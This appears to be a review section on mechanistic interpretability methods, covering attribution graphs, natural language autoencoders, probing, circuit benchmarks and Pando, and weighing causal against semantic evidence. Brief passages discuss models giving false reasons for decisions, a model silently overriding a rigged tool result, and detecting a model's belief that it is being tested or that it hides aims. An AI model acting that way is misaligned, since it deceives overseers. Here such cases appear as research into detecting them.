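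The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They had already grouped and labeled the features. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give words that weren't capitals.

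In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a group of "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features for some that weren't U.S. states had to be activated more strongly.

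### What the name adds

The swap confirms that the first group of features helps cause the answer and that replacing it with the second group changes the answer. The experiment would have had the same result if the researchers had called the groups 17 and 42. They could have predicted "Sacramento" without knowing what group 42 meant, because they had found that group on a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento".

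Labeling the group "Texas" implies that it should also be active for Houston and help the model name the state's governor or largest city. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state responding to Dallas, Houston and El Paso could represent Texas, just those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. The Dallas swap doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but testing a small Texan town and a city such as Atlanta would help.

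An example from arithmetic shows how easily people mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku computes 36 + 59, and they could check each feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. The researchers had mistaken it for a feature that represents sums ending in 5, based on passages of ordinary text. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but if the mistaken one were right, the feature would also be active for 37 + 58. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model's answers spread over several nearby numbers, which is consistent with either label.

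An intervention can also suggest an explanation that a similar intervention doesn't support. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these numbers.

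Other labels are too broad. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. There wasn't one, so any feature labelled "say 'during'" must represent something narrower.

### How closely the substitute matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the substitute's accuracy in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
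| How often it predicts the same next token as an 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' outputs in Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the model | 0.72 |
| Similarity in the direction of an intervention's effects one layer later (1 is identical) | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure covers only prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. It also applies to the substitute before the researchers add the error terms.

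The last two results, which bear most directly on causal faithfulness, suggest that the graphs predict nearby effects reasonably well. Over more layers, errors build up and the predicted size of an effect can become badly wrong, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

The Dallas interventions are a coarser test than these measurements, because they change whole groups of features and check the direction of the effects. Some of the checks also can't fail, because the method holds the earlier layers at fixed values while it makes the change, so any effects there automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Šekrst and Geld agree that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, since the original model has to produce the word "Sacramento".

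The substitute may also arrange causes differently from the original model. On a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph simpler but hid this reinforcement. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the simpler graph is less faithful.

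The method also takes attention patterns as given, which is a larger omission. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature for the word that follows "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

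### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text, so nobody has to name features. An activation is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one layer and token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation.

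The researchers train the two copies together. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, they report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In some early runs, the score rose even as the text became garbled, so a high score doesn't require readable text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The preliminary training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, so a summary of the preceding text is enough to partly reproduce an activation.

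The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active when the model read the question.

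The researchers also used the descriptions to intervene on the model. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the text and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The edit therefore corresponded to a direction in the model's state that affects what it writes.

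### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation well from a description doesn't show that the description is true. In their imagined example, a state is described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second half gives its function. If the first half is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second half won't lower the score. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

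The Dallas example works the same way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score the two phrases equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since real activations contain much more than one idea and wording usually makes some difference.

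An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives the argument some support. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the activation rather than truth, with true claims usually the closest. Both patterns were noisy, and the experiment didn't test claims about what a state does.

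False claims about the text also remained common throughout training, at about the same rate, even as the reconstructions improved. These claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The descriptions did get better at revealing facts that the researchers expected the activations to contain, though some gains were small. Better reconstruction can therefore make a description more informative without making each of its claims more reliable.

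Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept these limits. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, trusting claims more if they recur across nearby words, and treating them as hypotheses to test by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but hardest to follow where people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model of hiding its aims. Researchers know the right answer when they have planted a hidden aim in a test model, but not when they study a commercial model.

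Šekrst and Geld propose that each description should list what identifies the state separately from what the state supposedly does. An investigator could then edit a claim about what the state does and compare the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If they are the same, the score is no evidence for that claim. If they differ, the investigator can steer the model with the difference and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

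### Present but not used

A description can also be right about what an activation contains and still mislead, because the model may not use that information. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear example in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Each network received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is

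⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 100 by 16 gives 6.25, which rounds down to 6, so the digit is 6. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that they hadn't seen in training.

The formula suggests that a network computes B^D, then the quotient N / B^D, and then the remainder. At the position where the network reads D, probes recovered B^D with a score of 1.00 and the quotient with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Probes could also read these quantities fairly well from untrained networks, so the high scores alone don't confirm that the network uses this algorithm.

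Darade and Thorat then tested what the rest of the network uses from that position. They took the information that passes from it to the positions that produce the answer, and replaced it with the corresponding information from a second prompt. If the second prompt has N = 200 and the same base and digit position, its quotient is 12.5. The answer should then change from 6 to 12 if this route carried the quotient.

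When the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, the networks always kept their original answer. When it differed only in D, they gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the route passes on the digit position but not the quotient, even though a probe can find the quotient there.

This doesn't show that the networks never compute a quotient. A search for the most important connections found that information about N, B and D mostly travels separately and combines where the network produces its answer. Darade and Thorat didn't fully work out what happens there. But someone who relied on the probes would have put the quotient in the wrong place in the causal account, and a fluent description of the same activation could encourage the same mistake.

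### Whether the state is a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call some of a model's states beliefs, such as an unspoken belief that someone is testing it, which goes beyond saying what an activation contains. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions generally mentioned testing more or less often as expected, even when the model's own answers rarely or never mentioned it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it might represent an artificial style or the format of a benchmark and still respond to the same changes.

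In the other case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers and asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. The descriptions of its state mentioned that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference to steer the model only at the formula's last token. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

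At least four accounts of the state predict this result. Šekrst and Geld suggest the first three, and the experiment's design allows a fourth.

| What the state might be | Why the edit leads to more odd numbers |
|---|---|
| A belief that even numbers earn a reward | The model now expects a penalty for them |
| A representation of what the prompt says | The model responds as if the prompt mentioned a penalty |
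| A disposition to give an even number | The edit pushes the model directly towards odd numbers |
| Information about the reward, which the edit only weakens | The model follows the user's request, as it does without the formula |

The random vector doesn't rule out the fourth account, because it controls for general disruption but not for the loss of this particular information.

Further experiments could separate these accounts. To test for a disposition, researchers could reward odd numbers, ask for an even one and apply the same steering vector. If the vector pushes the model towards odd numbers, it should still produce them, but the other three accounts predict more even ones. Researchers could also restore the original formula and ask for any whole number. The model should give its usual mix of odd and even numbers if the edit only weakens the information, but fewer even numbers than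 usual if the model expects a penalty.

Distinguishing a belief from a representation of the prompt is harder. Researchers could add a warning before the formula, saying that it comes from an old file and no longer applies. The warning has to come first because a token's state depends only on the text up to that token. It should weaken a belief that even numbers earn a reward, but leave a representation of the formula's wording much the same. Researchers could also convey the rule through a list of past answers and their scores instead of the formula, and check whether the same state appears. A belief should affect other tasks too, such as advising someone else which number to choose.

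The four accounts predict different results in these experiments, so the experiments could resolve the disagreement between them. If the state passed every test, researchers would know what information it carries and how the model uses it. People could still disagree about whether that is enough to make it a belief, and more steering experiments wouldn't settle that.

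## How to state the gap and test for it

Arguments about what a feature or state means usually concern one model and one label, so comparing methods across systems requires a measurable claim. A method shows the gap on a system if its causal score is high but people who use its output answer semantic questions no better than people who don't.

### Two scores

The causal score measures how well a method's output predicts the effects of interventions that played no part in producing it. A prediction counts as correct if its error is within a tolerance chosen beforehand, as in Madsen and colleagues' inequality. Let p be the proportion of correct predictions, and p₀ the proportion for someone who always predicts no effect. Then

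causal score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A perfect explanation scores 1. The baseline matters because most interventions don't affect most parts. On the 6502, someone who always predicted no effect would have been right about more than 99% of transistor pairs.

The semantic score is a difference between two groups of users:

semantic score = accuracy with the output − accuracy without it

Both groups need the same time and the same access to the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends such comparisons, in which people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, find the causes of its errors and propose fixes, and researchers count how many of the fixes work. The review warns that these studies are expensive, and that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other fields. Whether there is a gap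 therefore depends on the group of users as well as on the method and the system.

A semantic score near zero can be misleading, because the questions may be so easy that nobody needs help or so hard that no explanation would be enough. Giving another group the system's full documentation can show whether the questions are too hard. The study also has to be large enough to rule out a useful gain, because a small study could miss one. Questions about function, representation and purpose need separate scores, because a method might help with one and not the others.

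### Why prediction is not enough

If a test only covers the system's outputs, anyone with a perfect simulator, such as the one for the 6502 processor, can get full marks without understanding the system, so the test would not detect the gap.

One remedy is to limit how much users may compute, for example to 50 gates of the 288-gate adder. Someone who knows that the circuit adds can immediately give its output for 1,000 and 24, but someone who has to trace the gates will reach the limit before finishing. Wu and colleagues use compact proofs to apply a similar standard to explanations of neural networks.

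The other remedy is to limit the length of the description. A user studies the method's output and writes a note too short to contain the netlist. Someone else then answers the questions from the note alone.

Questions about repair and modification are harder to answer by simulation, because the user has to find a change that produces a given result. But a user with a fast simulator could still try changes one after another, so these questions need limits too.

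### Scores for locating causes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has separate tracks for locating circuits and locating causal variables. Its tasks are completing sentences with the right name, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions.

In the circuit track, a method picks out the connections that matter for a task. The benchmark replaces everything else with its state on a contrasting input and measures m, the model's preference for the original input's answer over the contrasting input's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

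f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues compute two scores from f by averaging over circuits of many sizes. The first is the average of f itself, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that hurt the model's performance. The second, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance between f and 1. It is closer to a measure of causal faithfulness, and its best value is 0.

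The best methods in this track estimated each connection's effect from gradients (the model's sensitivity to small changes) or learned which connections to keep. In the variable track, distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's state into parts much as transcoders do, were no better than ordinary neurons.

Other researchers competed in a shared task later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the successful circuit entries combined several methods' scores or discarded connections whose effects were inconsistent across samples. They call the gains notable, but there was little room to improve on circuit-model distance, because the best earlier methods already scored between 0 and 0.18, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The entries beat these methods in three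 of the nine combinations of model and task they attempted, by 0.01 each time.

The gains in the variable track were larger. In one task, the model answers questions about a city's country, continent or language, and the method tries to change one attribute without changing the others. For country, distributed alignment search averaged 58% across layers in Llama 3.1, and two new methods with non-linear steps each reached 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that such methods might find variables the model doesn't have, the problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated.

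Both tracks measure only causal success, so a circuit can get a perfect score even if nobody knows what its components do. In the variable track, the investigator supplies the meaning in advance, such as "the position of the right answer", and the method only has to find where the model stores it.

The causal scores also have weaknesses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of same-sized circuits in which the one with higher faithfulness reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well on new inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test circuits on inputs the model gets wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer on such an input has missed whatever caused the model's mistake.

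Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, test the step these scores leave out. They give a language-model agent a circuit that researchers have already located and ask it what each component does. Their benchmark has 84 circuits, most of them planted, and 163 component descriptions to compare the answers with. The agents produced useful explanations but had trouble checking them reliably.

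### Pando: predicting decisions with and without tools

*Pando* (2026) comes closest to measuring a semantic score. Its main results come from 720 small language models that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of ten facts in the prompt. For example, one model judges whether a request violates a policy, and answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven facts don't affect its answer.

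If a model explains its decisions accurately, an investigator can learn the reasons for them just by asking it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to give the true reason, some to give a false reason based on unrelated facts, and some to give no reason.

An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and, in some conditions, the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten prompts. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 new cases. Like the short note, the rule is a bottleneck, because GPT-4.1 has to work from it. The table shows the percentage of new decisions the agents predicted correctly.

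| Added to the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model gave true reasons, asking it for them worked best. When it didn't, gradients and relevance patching raised accuracy by about three to five points. Relevance patching traces an output back to the parts of the input that produced it. Its advantage was largest, at about ten points, when the agent saw only three decisions. The other tools didn't reliably help.

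The gains depend on what the agents are asked to do. Zhong and colleagues also scored them on naming the right facts, using a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. For models that gave no reasons, agents with relevance patching scored 78.4, compared with 61.6 for agents with only the ten decisions. That lead of nearly 17 points compares with less than five for predictions, because an agent can know which facts matter and still get the thresholds wrong.

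Much of the tools' advantage might come from being designed to look for the right kind of rule. A simple program that ignored the model's internals and considered only decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5. It did about as well as gradients, and nearly matched relevance patching on models that gave false reasons.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was in the rule. For facts with two possible values, this accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but no more than about 2% for sparse autoencoders and for a tool that converts intermediate states into words. That last tool's scores depended mostly on which fact it was scoring, whether or not the model used that fact. Information can be present without affecting the decision, as with the quotient that Darade and Thorat's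 probes recovered.

The failure of circuit tracing here isn't enough to show the gap, because Pando doesn't measure whether each tool's output was causally faithful. Pando used transcoders trained on the original model, not on the versions that had learned the rules. The graphs may have been wrong about the causes, which could explain why they didn't help.

### Comparing interpretations without stating them

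A method can also compare how two models work without describing either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Testing every such model is impossible, so they generate samples. They alter components that don't affect a model's performance on the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then ask whether a variant of model 1 has internal states closer to those of another variant of model 1 or to those of a variant of model 2, where "close" means that a linear map converts one set of states into the other with little error. They repeat this n times and do the same starting from model 2. If s is the total number of times a variant was at least as close to its own family, the congruity of the two models is

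1 − |s/n − 1|

Two models with the same interpretation should be indistinguishable, so own-family variants win about half the comparisons in each direction, and s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If own-family variants always win, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

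They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, though the families were also trained differently, which could make their internal states differ for other reasons.

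Congruity can save researchers a lot of work, because if they understand a small model and a large one is equivalent, they can apply the same interpretation to both. But someone still has to supply that interpretation. Sun and Toneva's definition even allows a circuit to count as its own interpretation, which they acknowledge is not very useful. An investigator could therefore show that two models work alike without knowing what either computes.

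### Specifying a meaning and finding its carrier

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) start from a meaning and look for the part of the model that represents it. Distributed alignment search requires a complete algorithm for the task, but their method requires only a list of the answers that the variable can lead to and a rule for how the answer should change when the variable's value changes.

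Their example is a question about the colour of coconuts with four options labelled X, C, P and A. The right answer, brown, is option C, in second place. In another question, the options are K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is in fourth place. If a few directions in the model's state carry the position of the right answer, copying them from the second question into the first should change its answer from C to A. The method adjusts the directions until such swaps have the specified effects. If h₁ and h₂ are the model's states on the two questions and π picks out the chosen directions, the state after the swap is

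πh₂ + (I − π)h₁

where I leaves a state unchanged, so everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's main tasks, the method did about as well as distributed alignment search given the same data and training, but it did worse on the questions about cities. The method needs no answer key because it takes its targets from the model's own answers. This helped with science questions that the model got wrong. When the researchers copied the position from such a question, the model's wrong answer carried over to the receiving question 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers.

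The directions still worked perfectly on new inputs that used lowercase letters for the options. But when the receiving question used digits for its options, the model's answer followed the copied position less than half the time, even though the model usually answered such questions correctly. "The position of the right answer" is therefore an accurate label for what the directions carry, but the model doesn't always rely on those directions alone.

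Muratore and Mathis caution that the directions may not be unique, and that they could change the answer by a route unrelated to the named variable. For some meanings, no directions work well. For the carry in two-digit addition, their method averaged 52% across layers in Llama 3.1 and distributed alignment search averaged 54%, compared with 26% for random directions. The model may not use a carry as people do. Their method also tests a meaning that someone has already thought of, so it can't help a user who doesn't know what to look for.

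### A two-by-two experiment

The following design is this reference's own illustration, not a published experiment. It uses a circuit of about 400 gates that takes three 8-bit numbers, multiplies two of them and adds the third. The organisers built the circuit, so they know the right answers. They number its wires in random order and tell everyone that a high voltage means 1, which rules out the inverted reading, where a high voltage means 0.

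All four groups of participants receive records of the circuit's wires on 20 random inputs, and some also receive the causal graph, the names, or both.

| | Names withheld | Names given |
|---|---|---|
| Graph withheld | The 20 records | The records and a list of named wires and gates |
| Graph given | The records and every gate and connection | The records, the graph and the names |

The names describe roles in the calculation, such as "fours digit of the added number" or "carry", but not what anyone uses the circuit for. Experiments on renamed programs correspond to the bottom row of this table, because the language models always had the code.

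Participants study their materials for a day and keep one page of notes. They then use the notes to answer questions, with five minutes for each and no simulator. At two seconds per gate, tracing the circuit would take more than 13 minutes.

| Ability | Question | Answer in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the output wires show for these inputs? | The inputs are 24, 10 and 30, so the wires show 270 |
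| Repair | One gate is stuck at 0, and these outputs are wrong. Which of four gates is it? | The result is 8 too low when one factor's twos digit and the other's fours digit are both 1, so it is the gate that multiplies those digits |
| Modification | Which wires should be held at 0 so that the circuit only multiplies? | The eight wires of the added number |

The graph is the circuit's actual netlist, so its causal score is 1. Its semantic score is the difference between the two groups without names. The invented results below would show a gap.

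| | Names withheld | Names given |
|---|---|---|
| Graph withheld | 10% | 40% |
| Graph given | 12% | 85% |

The graph raises scores by only two points without names but by 45 with them, so participants can use a graph once they know what its parts stand for. If the group with only the graph had scored 70%, there would be no gap for these users and questions. Another group could receive plausible but false names, to test whether people check names against the graph or just trust them.

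To show that the gap exists in practice rather than in principle, the organisers must also show that the unnamed graph contains the answers. It contains the answer to the modification question, because sixteen of the inputs go into AND gates that multiply pairs of digits and the other eight go straight to adders, so an analyst can find the added number without any names. If experts or a program can answer the remaining questions from the same graph, then the participants failed to extract information that was there.

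A larger version of the experiment could use the 6502 instead of this circuit, but many participants would already know something about the 6502, which would raise the scores of the groups that aren't given names.

### Same wiring, different uses

To establish underdetermination in principle, the organisers need a pair of systems with identical wiring but different right answers. Whatever the result from a single system, someone could always argue that the participants didn't look hard enough.

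Suppose the organisers put one copy of the circuit in a parking machine and another in a device that prints plumbers' bills. In both, the added number is a fixed charge, so both circuits output that charge for zero hours. This is correct for the plumber, who charges for the visit even if there is nothing to do, but it is a fault in the parking machine, because the car park lets drivers leave free if they don't stay. The organisers choose one device at random for each participant, provide only its circuit's graph and ask whether the output for zero hours is a fault.

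The two graphs are the same, so nobody can do better than 50% on average, however much time or computing they have. A result that Zhong and colleagues prove for Pando makes this precise. If I is the information a tool's output adds about the answer, beyond what users already have, then the best possible gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2)

with I measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. An output that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most ten points. Zhong and colleagues state the result for a model's yes-or-no decisions, but their proof works for any question with two answers. For the paired devices, the graph adds no information about which device it came from, so I is 0 and the gain must be too. The bound sets no such limit on the questions about function, because a complete netlist determines every output.

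Another group could receive the graph together with a record of what the device is connected to and how people use it. If that group can tell which output is a fault, the missing information was in the circuit's surroundings.
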